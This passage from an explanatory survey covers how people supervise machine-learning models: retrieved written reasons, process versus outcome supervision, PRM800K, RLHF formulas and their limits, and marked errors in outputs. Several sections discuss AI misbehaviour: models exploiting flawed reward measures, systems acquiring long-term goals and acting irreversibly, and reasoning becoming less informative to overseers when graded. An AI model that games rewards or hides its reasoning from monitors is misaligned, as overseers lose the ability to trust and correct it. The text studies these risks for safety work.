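When the reason is a target, the model sees only the premise and hypothesis and has to write both "neutral" and "Not all babies are blonde." The cross-entropy loss then covers every word of the reason as well as the label. Researchers hope that learning to write the reason will also improve the label. Hase and Bansal cite four studies that tried this and found no improvement on the task. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent reasons without any effect on its task performance. Similarly, in some of the experiments with attention losses, the attribution map changed but the predictions hardly did.

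To turn a reason into a prior, someone must decide what it implies for the model. One possible rule is that the label is neutral if the hypothesis gives a person a characteristic that the premise doesn't mention and that not everyone has. The reason can also identify a feature, such as the word "blonde", which Stacey and colleagues' word-matching method would mark here. Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty is also a prior, because it turns a person's mark into a constraint on the network.

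Rules are easier to extract from explanations that annotators write with a program in mind. TACRED is a dataset for identifying relations, such as marriage, between people or things named in a sentence. For a sentence about a woman whose husband died in 1995, the annotator's reason for the label is that "s husband" appears between the two names and that at most five words separate them. A program can search unlabelled sentences for this pattern and label the matches, which it can't do with an explanation like "Not all babies are blonde" because it contains no such pattern.

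The same information can sometimes take more than one of these forms. Suppose a model is learning the slope of a line through the origin from a single point, (1, 1). A teacher who wants it to learn a slope of 2 can add a second point, (1, 3), so that the line with the smallest squared error has that slope. The teacher could instead build in a strong expectation that the slope is 2.

### When written reasons can help

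Hase and Bansal chose retrieval and invented a task to test when it works. Each input is a list of 20 integers. One example begins with 962 and 1, and also contains two 80s, one 40, seven 17s and two 27s. Its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which means that for lists beginning with 962, the numbers to compare are either 80 with 40 or 17 with 27. A 1 in second place selects the first pair, and a 2 selects the other. The label for this list is 1 because it has more 80s than 40s.

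The training set had 5,000 lists with 500 different first numbers, ten lists for each. Without explanations, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, got less than 65% of the test lists right (guessing would give 50%). With retrieved explanations, it got over 98% right. Training on 50,000 lists without explanations gave only 87%, so in this task adding explanations helped more than using ten times as much data.

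The advantage disappeared when there were only a few different first numbers, which meant there were many more examples of each. RoBERTa could then learn from the lists and labels alone which numbers to compare. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations can help only if they make it easier for the model to infer something relevant that isn't obvious from the input.

They add five conditions for learning to use retrieved explanations:

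- **An easily computed feature has to connect a new example with the right explanation.** When the researchers removed the first number from the lists, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
- **Explanations must be relevant to other examples.** In a harder version, every test list began with a number that did not occur in training. Retrieval raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points when similar first numbers went with similar numbers to compare, and by 4.3 points when they did not.
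- **The classifier must be able to interpret the explanations.** It needs either to have learned this already or to have training data from which it can learn it.
- **The classifier must be reasonably good before the retrieval model starts training.** Training the two together from the start failed.
- **The retrieval model must also start out reasonably good.** Retrieval worked with a network that had already learned to compare the meanings of sentences, but not with ordinary RoBERTa in that role.

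The condition about interpretation matters most for shortcuts. In another experiment, the two comparisons always agreed in the training lists, so a list with more 80s than 40s also had more 17s than 27s. Only one comparison determined the label, but both predicted it. In the test lists they agreed half the time, and accuracy was about 75%, even with the right explanations. A model would get this score by answering 1 whenever a list had more 80s than 40s or more 17s than 27s, because it would be right on all the lists where the comparisons agree and on half of the others.

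Naming just the two numbers that mattered did not help either, even when the comparisons agreed only by chance in training. A person would read "80, 40" after a list as an instruction, but RoBERTa processed them as two more numbers in the sequence. It reached over 99% accuracy when it had the full explanations and the comparisons often disagreed in training. A model can therefore use an explanation to tell a real cue from a shortcut only if it can interpret the explanation, and it cannot learn to do so from labels that both cues always predict.

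Hase and Bansal then tried retrieval on three existing datasets. SemEval, like TACRED, is about relations within a sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest training set and the full one, with a 95% margin of error for the difference:

| Dataset | Training examples | Labels only | With retrieved reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83 | 85.04 | 0.21 ± 1.00 |
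| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | 0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21 | 75.73 | 0.52 ± 2.29 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24 | 84.51 | 0.28 ± 0.81 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29 | 88.59 | 0.30 ± 0.71 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and neither are those at the training sizes in between. Increasing the number of labelled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 made a significant difference of 1.28 points.

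The researchers think that at least one of their conditions fails for these datasets, but they cannot tell which. TACRED has only 169 written reasons and SemEval 203, which may be too few. e-SNLI has a reason for every training pair, so a shortage can't be the problem there. A likelier cause is that the reasons add little, since a model trained on a large amount of text has probably already learned that babies can have other hair colours. Even a gain as large as the one Stacey and colleagues got on SNLI from the same reasons would be too small to detect in this experiment.

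The results are weaker evidence about current language models, because RoBERTa dates from 2019 and later models interpret written instructions far better. Hase and Bansal expected written reasons to add less as models stored more knowledge, but they also expected models to become better at using the reasons they were given.

### Judging the steps of a model's solution

Large language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can judge what they write. Process supervision trains a model on judgements of each step, while outcome supervision uses only the final result. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (2025), process supervision reveals the reward for every step, while outcome supervision reveals only the total reward for the whole solution.

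Suppose that a jar holds 64 sweets, 16 of them red, and that the question is how likely a randomly chosen sweet is not to be red, in percent. A model writes:

1. The chance of a red sweet is 16/64.
2. Cancelling the 6 in 16 with the 6 in 64 leaves 1/4.
3. The chance of a sweet that isn't red is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.
4. As a percentage, 3/4 is 75%.

Outcome supervision labels the whole solution correct because the answer is right, although the method in step 2 is nonsense that happens to work for these two numbers. If the jar held 62 sweets, the same method would turn 16/62 into 1/2 and give an answer of 50% instead of about 74%. Outcome supervision would then label the solution wrong without identifying which of the four steps was at fault. A person who judged each step would reject step 2 in both cases.

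The two kinds of supervision usually train different reward models. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model takes a question q and a complete solution x and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model estimates a probability for each step:

pₜ = PRM( [q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ )

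Here xₜ is step t, which the model judges in the light of the question and the steps before it.

### The first large collection of step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested process supervision on MATH, a set of difficult competition-style mathematics problems. They built their largest models on GPT-4. A generator model wrote solutions with one step per line. Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but did not clearly help, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable.

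The annotators knew the correct final answer but did not have a model solution, so that they would not favour one method. Before the main phase, they had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. For the solution about the sweets, they would have labelled steps 1 and 2 and left the other two unlabelled. Stopping early kept the work close to that of judging a whole solution without an answer key, because either task requires a person to look for the first mistake.

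The researchers picked solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly on their current process reward model, because random solutions would have wasted much of the annotators' time on obvious errors. Each chosen solution had to contain at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. They retrained the reward model between rounds and repeated the process ten times. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Only 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, but 73% of the steps are correct.

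Training a process reward model on these labels works much like ordinary language-model training. After each step, the model predicts the annotator's label, again with a cross-entropy loss. To score a complete solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct. If the reward model gave the four steps about the sweets 0.98, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.97, the score would be

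0.98 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.04

A solution that divided both numbers by 16 instead might get step scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98, which multiply to give 0.87. Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.95 each score only 0.36. The researchers also considered using the lowest step score, which avoids this.

They used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions for each problem, and the highest-scoring one became the answer. This method solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems held out of training. The process reward model chose better than an outcome reward model for every number of solutions they tried, and its lead grew with the number. It also did better on recent school and competition exams, which were too new to have been in the training data. The table gives the percentage of questions answered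 correctly when each method chose from 100 solutions. Majority vote means taking the most common answer.

| Exam | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 60 |
| AP Physics | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 45 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 | 84 |
| All | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 | 234 |

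These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the step labels, because the outcome reward model had learned from different solutions and about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. Every small reward model learned from the same solutions, and only the labels differed. Step labels worked best at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large model came next, because it could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Labels from checking the final answer did worst.

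The same experiment suggested that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful. But a large model did the labelling, so the result applies to human step labels only as far as the model judged steps as a person would. All the tests counted a solution as a success if its final answer was right, so they show that process supervision selects more right answers but don't directly measure how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound.

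In 2022, Uesato and co-authors found that process supervision and outcome supervision led to similar accuracy in primary-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of data, since their own results also suggest that a little process supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

### Step labels without people

Few teams can pay for 800,000 human judgements, so researchers began to generate step labels automatically. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four systems that do this by Monte Carlo estimation, which uses repeated random sampling to estimate a quantity. Typically, a program takes a solution up to a given step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how many attempts reach the known answer. If 14 out of 16 do, the step gets a score of 0.875. If only one does, the solution probably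 contains an error at or before that step.

This would work well in the version with 62 sweets, because most attempts that continue from 16/62 would reach the right answer and most that continue from 1/2 would not, so the scores would point to step 2. With 64 sweets, nearly every attempt that continues from 1/4 would end in 75%, so step 2 would get a high score. Labels of this kind estimate whether a step leads to the right answer, so they can miss the same invalid reasoning that a final-answer label misses. They are a more detailed form of outcome supervision, even though they are used to train a process reward model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* also distinguishes the kind of reward model from the kind of data used to train it.

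By 2026, researchers had extended process reward models to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a single action, such as opening a file, is often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so its score again has to come from the task's outcome. In other recent work, Kamoi and co-authors take step labels from formal verification tools, which check reasoning by strict logical rules. These labels do not depend on the final answer, but the tools work only on steps they can translate into a formal language.

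*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also objects to process reward models in general. A growing share of language-model training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer matches a known one. A process reward model replaces that check with another neural network's prediction, which is hard to inspect and may be exploited by the main model. The paper proposes that a program also check each step, by testing whether it takes and returns the right types of data. This needs no annotation, but checking types alone would accept step 2, which takes a fraction and returns a fraction.

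### The case for supervising the process

Lightman and colleagues attribute their results to easier credit assignment, the same advantage that Zaidan and colleagues claimed for highlighted phrases. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake, so labelling one more solution as wrong gives a reward model little information. Step labels show where the solution first went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision. It rewards reasoning that people have approved, which should make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Outcome supervision rewards whatever produces a good result, so a model may learn to exploit flaws in how results are measured. Safety methods often make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. In these experiments the safer method also gave better results, so the tax was negative. Lightman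 and colleagues caution that nobody knew how far this result would hold outside mathematics.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a similar idea for long real-world projects. An AI system works in isolation and then proposes one step, such as sending an email. People carefully examine and rate a sample of the proposals before any of those steps are taken, and these ratings train the system. Each rating affects only the work that went into that proposal. The system is therefore never rewarded for the real-world success of an earlier action, so training cannot teach it that acquiring money or influence leads to reward.

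Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, agrees that this would solve the narrow problem of training that directly rewards a system for gaining power. The ratings could still teach a system to make its proposals look better than they are, but he considers that much less dangerous. His three main objections are to Karnofsky's proposal, not to labelling the steps of mathematics problems.

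Supervising proposals doesn't reveal the process that produced them. The system might think for five hours before it proposes an email, and under Karnofsky's definition nobody has to see any of that thinking. Byrnes writes that the name "process-based" mixes up the plan to rate the proposals with the hope that nothing more dangerous happens between them.

Byrnes also expects that a capable system could develop long-term goals even if people rate only its next step. Raters care about consequences, so the system must predict them to propose good steps. A system that had come to favour certain outcomes would often get good ratings for that reason, and training would then strengthen the preference. Any conflict between this preference and what the raters want might appear only in a new situation, where the system could do something irreversible before a bad rating had any effect. Researchers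 call this goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes thinks that preventing it will require intervening directly in a system's motivations, and that process supervision does not make this easier.

His last objection is that the alignment tax would be very high. A system designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This may be an excellent question, but a person would need to know a great deal about the design so far to recognise that. Because the system optimises only for a good rating, the person must be able to pick out the one useful proposal from thousands that look similar, not just confirm that the question is reasonable. In the extreme case, the person would have to redo much of the project.

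The system would also avoid steps whose value people could not see in advance. Byrnes's example is move 37 in a game of Go played by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Expert commentators said their teachers would have punished them for playing moves in AlphaGo's style.

Byrnes accepts that the tax may be zero or negative for today's systems, so Lightman and colleagues' results do not contradict him. He thinks a step in a large project would not be easy to judge, but a step in a mathematics problem is, because everything the annotator needs is in the question and the lines above. Lightman and colleagues' annotators also had the final answer. The disagreement is about how quickly judging becomes harder as the work gets longer and more specialised, and experiments on school and competition problems cannot settle that. Byrnes also warns that his view depends on a particular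 expectation about how future AI will work, and that there may be good replies he has not found.

### Why developers may choose not to grade reasoning

Lightman and colleagues never trained the generator on the reward model's scores. Rewarding a model for the reasoning it writes can make that reasoning less informative about how the model reaches its answers. Developers have a practical reason to avoid this, since they read the reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour.

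In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI set out guidelines for reinforcement learning with its most advanced models. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Following this consistently takes some care, since graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning.) A developer who follows the guideline can still reward the final answer but cannot correct bad reasoning directly during that training.

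## How explanation annotation compares with reinforcement learning from human feedback

People who mark evidence or check reasoning steps have to indicate what makes an answer right or wrong. In RLHF, people only choose the better of two answers. This lets them supervise tasks that have no single right answer, such as writing a story, but the training data never includes the reasons for their choices.

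### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. They first wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 of these examples.

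The resulting model then wrote several answers to each new request. An annotator ranked four to nine answers at a time from best to worst. A ranking gives a preferred answer for every pair, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine answers yield 36. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 requests.

The next step is to fit the reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score of an answer. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

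P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator preferred A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the annotator preferred B. Gradient descent changes the reward model's weights to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with larger changes when the prediction was further off.

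Only the difference between the scores matters, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability. A high score means that people would probably prefer the answer to others, but it can still be wrong, because one answer wins the comparison even when both are wrong. The size of the difference reflects how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly. If 69% of annotators choose A, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.8, even if they chose A because it is very slightly better.

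In the last step, the main model writes answers to further requests and the reward model scores them, without a person judging any of them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, while limiting the size of each update. The quantity to maximise, averaged over requests x and answers y, is

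r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the main model now gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this step. The second term penalises drift from the starting model. Suppose an answer scores 1.2 and has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start. With β = 0.05, the total is 1.2 − 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.97.

The drift penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the main model's outputs close to that data. The penalty can be weaker when the reward model is more accurate. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a penalty weight (β) of 0.05 in most experiments but 0.0325 with its largest reward models, which are harder to exploit.

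The penalty still allows a lot of drift. If training reached the exact maximum of the formula with β = 0.05, a score advantage of 0.8 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by exp(0.8 / 0.05), or about nine million. Small errors in the reward model could then have very large effects. Developers stop training well before it reaches that maximum. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, going through the data more than once brought no improvement, and training sometimes collapsed completely.

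RLHF optimises for human preference, and by that standard InstructGPT was a clear success. Annotators preferred the answers of its largest version to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion adjustable weights to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT lost some accuracy on standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of this by mixing in ordinary training on text.

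### What each method can change

| | Explanation annotation | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Which parts of an input support the answer, or should not matter | Which of several complete outputs is better |
| Whether they need to know the right answer | Usually, because a mark justifies a label | No, but they have to recognise the better output |
| Access to the model's internals | An explanation loss usually needs it; edited inputs do not | Comparisons need only outputs; the last step has to change the model's weights |
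| What the method can shape | The evidence behind a prediction | Open-ended behaviour, such as tone, helpfulness or refusing a request |
| Typical failure | The attribution map matches the marks, but the model still relies on something else | Outputs score well with the reward model but are no better for people |

RLHF cannot separate two models that give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose two models describe chest scans in identical words throughout training, but one responds to the lesion and the other to a hospital's stamp in the corner. Annotators would rate their descriptions equally. The RLHF formula depends on the main model only through its output probabilities, so the two models would also get the same reward and the same drift penalty. Correct labels have the same problem in Decoy MNIST, where a model can use the grey square instead of the digit. A radiologist who outlines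 the lesion supplies the missing information, although an explanation loss may fail to make the model use it.

The reward model can learn a shortcut too. If longer answers usually win because they contain more facts, length predicts the annotators' choices, and a reward model could give high scores to padding. A shortcut harms an ordinary classifier when the data changes, and the last step of RLHF causes such a change by making the main model produce more of whatever scores well. Padded answers that were rare among the original comparisons can then become common.

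The great advantage of RLHF is that annotators don't need to be able to produce the right output themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, InstructGPT researcher Leike gives the example of buying a smartphone, where choosing the phone you prefer is much easier than building one. Explanation annotation gives up some of this advantage, because an annotator may notice that a summary is misleading without being able to identify the phrase that makes it so.

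### How much information a judgement contains

A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question. If an annotator marks each of the 20 words in a sentence as relevant or irrelevant, there are 2²⁰ possible results, so the marks carry at most 20 bits. By this measure, marking one such sentence can provide as much information as 20 comparisons.

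These are upper limits, which an annotation reaches only if all the possible results are equally likely in advance. Marks are usually more predictable. If annotators always highlight one continuous phrase, a 20-word sentence allows only 210 highlights, and the limit falls from 20 bits to 7.7. If they nearly always mark words that express feelings, a program could guess most of the marks. Joshi and colleagues' general word list often worked as well as marking each review by hand, which suggests that many of the marks in film reviews were predictable in this way.

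A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information, and it provides less when annotators disagree. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair of answers were equally hard to judge, each annotator would have chosen the more popular answer about 84% of the time, and one annotator's choice would provide about 0.36 bits of information about which answer most annotators prefer.

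A large number of comparisons can also contain less information than you would expect from their number. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, but there are only 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so the ranking holds at most 18.5 bits. Many of the comparisons follow from others. If A is better than B and B is better than C, comparing A with C adds nothing. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from each ranking together.

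More bits do not necessarily improve the model. Random marks can contain the full 20 bits but no information about the task, and in experiments by Shrestha and colleagues they raised accuracy as much as human marks did. By contrast, the biologist answered a single yes/no question about the background of the leaf images, and the answer helped to correct the network.

Some judgements also can't be tied to a particular part of an answer. If an answer leaves out an important fact, there is no wrong word to highlight, but a person who compares it with a fuller answer can still prefer the fuller one.

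Information per hour is a better basis for choosing between methods than information per judgement. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that annotators working on long answers to factual questions took about six minutes per question, whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers in pairs. Comparing long texts is slow because annotators have to find the errors even if they record only which text is better.

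### Marking the errors in an output

Wu and colleagues used these marks in RLHF. In answers to factual questions, annotators marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or unsupported by the source passages. They also noted whether each answer left out important information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of error and used all three to train the main model.

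In one illustration, a model explains how water boils at high altitude. Its first sentence wrongly states that water takes longer to boil there, and gets a reward of +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. The second sentence correctly adds that the boiling point is lower, and gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for accuracy. After the last sentence, the answer gets +0.3 for completeness. Ordinary RLHF would give the whole answer one score, and the model would have to learn from many other answers which sentence was responsible for that score.

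Annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or clause contained one. The researchers therefore assigned rewards to whole sentences or clauses, which discarded some of the information in the marks. Agreement was still higher than for comparisons, probably because "is this false?" is a more definite question than "which is better?". The reward model for completeness predicted annotators' judgements on 70.9% of pairs, while the one for overall preference did so on 57.2%, little better than guessing.

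The effect on the main model was smaller. On 200 test questions, annotators rated the model trained on marked errors better overall in 61 cases, worse in 49, and tied in 90. Chance could easily produce that difference. The evidence is stronger for particular qualities. The model's answers were more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19, and annotators also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in them.

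This experiment changed two things at once, because the rewards distinguished kinds of error as well as locations. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of location in an experiment on toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. One version of training scored the complete text, while the other scored the text after each sentence and rewarded that sentence if toxicity fell or penalised it if toxicity rose. For example, a sentence that raises toxicity from 0.1 to 0.7 gets −0.6. These rewards add up to the score for the complete text, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in when the reward arrives.

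Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end and to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence, which also kept the text more fluent. Local feedback therefore does seem to help with credit assignment, as Zaidan and colleagues argued for highlighted phrases and Lightman and colleagues for labelled steps. But a classifier, rather than people, supplied the rewards, so the experiment shows that knowing where an error is helps training, but doesn't show that people can provide that information well. The same classifier also measured the result, so part of the improvement could come from exploiting its mistakes.

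Separate reward models also show how one kind of feedback can go wrong without the others. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, answers grew from an average length of 102 to 179, because the model copied large parts of the source passages. When they removed the reward for accuracy, the answers became short and direct, but many contained invented facts. A single overall preference would hide this trade-off, but developers can partly control it by changing the weights of the three rewards.

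Annotators can also mark errors in images. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected such marks for about 18,000 computer-generated pictures in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*. Annotators clicked on parts that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, or that did not match the written request. They then selected the words that were depicted incorrectly, and gave scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, fit with the request, beauty and overall quality. Three people annotated each picture. Their scores were identical for about a quarter of the pictures and within one point of each other for about 85%.

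The researchers trained one network to predict all these judgements. Its plausibility scores correlated with the human scores at up to 0.69, compared with 0.50 for a standard image network trained on the same data. For overall quality, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.34. The two networks also differed in design and earlier training, so this comparison does not show that the marks made the scores more accurate.

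The clearest benefit of the marks is that a predicted map of a picture's flaws shows which part to repaint, whereas a low score shows only that the picture is bad. Liang and colleagues report that repainting these regions improved the pictures. They also used the predicted scores to choose training examples for an image generator, and the generator's pictures improved even though it had made none of the annotated pictures.

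Wu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues partly avoid the weakness of an explanation loss by training a network to predict the marks as part of its output, instead of forcing its attention weights or gradients to match them. In the system for factual questions, the prediction that a sentence is false is also that sentence's reward. The reward model therefore cannot match the mark while basing the reward on a different verdict, although it can still reach the right verdict through a shortcut. But the network for images predicts the map and the scores in separate final layers, and nothing in the loss requires a low plausibility score to depend on the region that the map highlights.

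### Approval with marked image regions

In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Guan, Verma and colleagues trained game-playing systems with two kinds of human feedback. The trainer watches a system play, judges some of its actions good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter. In a driving game, these might be the player's car and the cars ahead. The system also learns from the game's score.

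The researchers made several copies of the picture, blurring everything outside the boxes to a different degree in each. They trained the system to apply the same judgement to the copies as to the original, and to give every possible action the same value in both. This is close to the input-editing version of Invariance that Ying and colleagues later tested.

The main experiments used a simulated trainer, built from a system that already played well and hand-written rules for finding the relevant objects. In a simple taxi game and in Pong, adding boxes to the judgements reduced the amount of play and feedback needed by about 35%. In Montezuma's Revenge, another of the five games, the boxes gave little or no advantage over plain judgements.

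The controls make this result more convincing than a comparison with plain judgements would. Blurring or cropping the pictures without regard to the boxes did not help, and made the results worse in some games, so the gain did not come simply from having more, varied pictures. Guan and colleagues also tried an explanation loss, which trains the system to match its attention map to the boxes, but the system then failed to learn to play any of the five games usefully. They suggest that matching the map conflicted with learning to win, in a kind of training that is already unstable.

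A trial with human trainers covered only the driving game, with three runs of each method. In up to 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes and 2,405 without, a reduction of only 16%, and the system learned faster with the boxes. Software helped to limit the extra work by finding and tracking the cars and lanes, so trainers mostly had to deselect what did not matter. This would be harder in a task where the relevant evidence is not a set of recognisable objects.

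### Gaze and written comments

Eye-tracking could in principle add information to a comparison without extra work for the annotator. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave reward models predictions of how long people look at each word as additional input. They generated these predictions from the text with existing programs and did not record anyone reading the answers.

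The table shows the percentage of cases in which the reward model based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an openly available language model, gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. The range covers six combinations of gaze measurements and ways of adding them.

| Preference dataset | Test pairs | Text only | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 416 | 65.9 | 68.9 to 70.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 364 | 54.7 | 58.5 to 62.3 |

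The best results were about 18 more correct pairs on OASST1 and 28 more on HelpSteer2. All six combinations helped on both datasets, but it is unclear why. The predictions come from the same text the reward model already reads, so they cannot show how an annotator read a particular answer or why that person preferred it. They might give the reward model some useful general knowledge about reading, and they might also act as regularisation, since each reward model learned from only about 6,000 comparisons.

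Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared each reward model only with the same model without gaze. Repeating the training with shuffled reading times would help distinguish the two explanations, as random marks did for HINT. The text-only models were also weak. On a third set of pairs, one of them was right only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, so its improvement to about 60% is little evidence of what gaze would add to a good reward model. The researchers left using the reward models to train a main model to future work.

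Written comments can convey information that marks and gaze data cannot, such as what an answer should have included. Wu and colleagues describe two ways earlier systems used them. Some systems store people's comments and retrieve the relevant ones for new requests, much like the retrieved reasons that Hase and Bansal tested. In others, a model revises its output in response to a comment, a reward model chooses the best revision, and the main model learns to imitate it. This second approach turns a comment into an example of a better answer, so the main model does not have to interpret comments after training.

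### What remains of the human comparison

In the InstructGPT procedure, people supplied both the example answers and all the comparisons. Developers can now do without a separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model directly on the comparisons. They can also have another language model make the comparisons instead of people, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that AI feedback is faster and cheaper to collect than human feedback, and that developers increasingly use language models for annotation that people used to do.

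For some tasks, a program rather than a person can check the output, such as by running tests on code. OpenAI's guidelines on automated graders imply that software does at least part of the judging when the company trains its most advanced models.

These replacements suit different tasks. A program can check a sum but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. The reward for the letter still has to come from a preference, and a language model that supplies one draws on what it learned from people's writing and choices. People then write the AI judge's instructions, or make a smaller set of comparisons to test it, instead of judging every training example. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in one instruction affects every example the judge evaluates.

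### Weaknesses that both methods share

Explanation losses and RLHF both replace a person's judgement with a measure that a computer can calculate repeatedly. Explanation losses use the agreement between an attribution map and a person's annotation, while RLHF uses the reward model's score. Training then optimises this substitute, so Goodhart's law applies to both methods. Developers can weaken the optimisation by lowering λ, the weight on the explanation loss, or raising β, the weight on RLHF's KL penalty. Either change limits the damage from a bad substitute, but also reduces how much the model learns from a good one.

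Both methods also have to combine the judgements of people who disagree. Liang and colleagues took a majority vote on which words of a request a picture didn't match, so a mistake that only one of the three annotators noticed was left out of the data. A reward model can also miss an unusual preference, because its score reflects the choices that annotators made most often. InstructGPT's reward models carried over fairly well to new people, predicting 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose judgements they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. But all the annotators belonged to one team of about 40 contractors working mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with the stated preferences of that group, not with human values in general.

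Annotators' judgements also depend on their instructions. InstructGPT's annotators were told to prioritise helpfulness during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore prefer different answers in the two phases without changing their mind. Instructions affect explanation annotations too, for example by specifying when to stop marking.

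Finally, both methods are limited by what people can evaluate. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked annotators whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. Leike expects RLHF to start failing when AI systems take on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate, because people's ability to evaluate does not grow as AI improves. Asking for marks as well as comparisons does not remove this limit, since someone who cannot find a subtle bug in a large program can neither highlight the faulty line nor reliably prefer the version without it.

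## When there is too much for people to label

People may be able to judge any one of a system's outputs but not have time to judge them all. The time they need depends on how long each judgement takes and how many the system requires.

### What an annotation costs

Zaidan and colleagues timed two paid students (A1 and A2) and two of the researchers (AX and AY) as they annotated film reviews. They only labeled some reviews as positive or negative, and for others they also highlighted their reasons. The table gives their times in seconds per kilobyte of text (about 1,000 characters).

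| Annotator | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights | Ratio | Highlights per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
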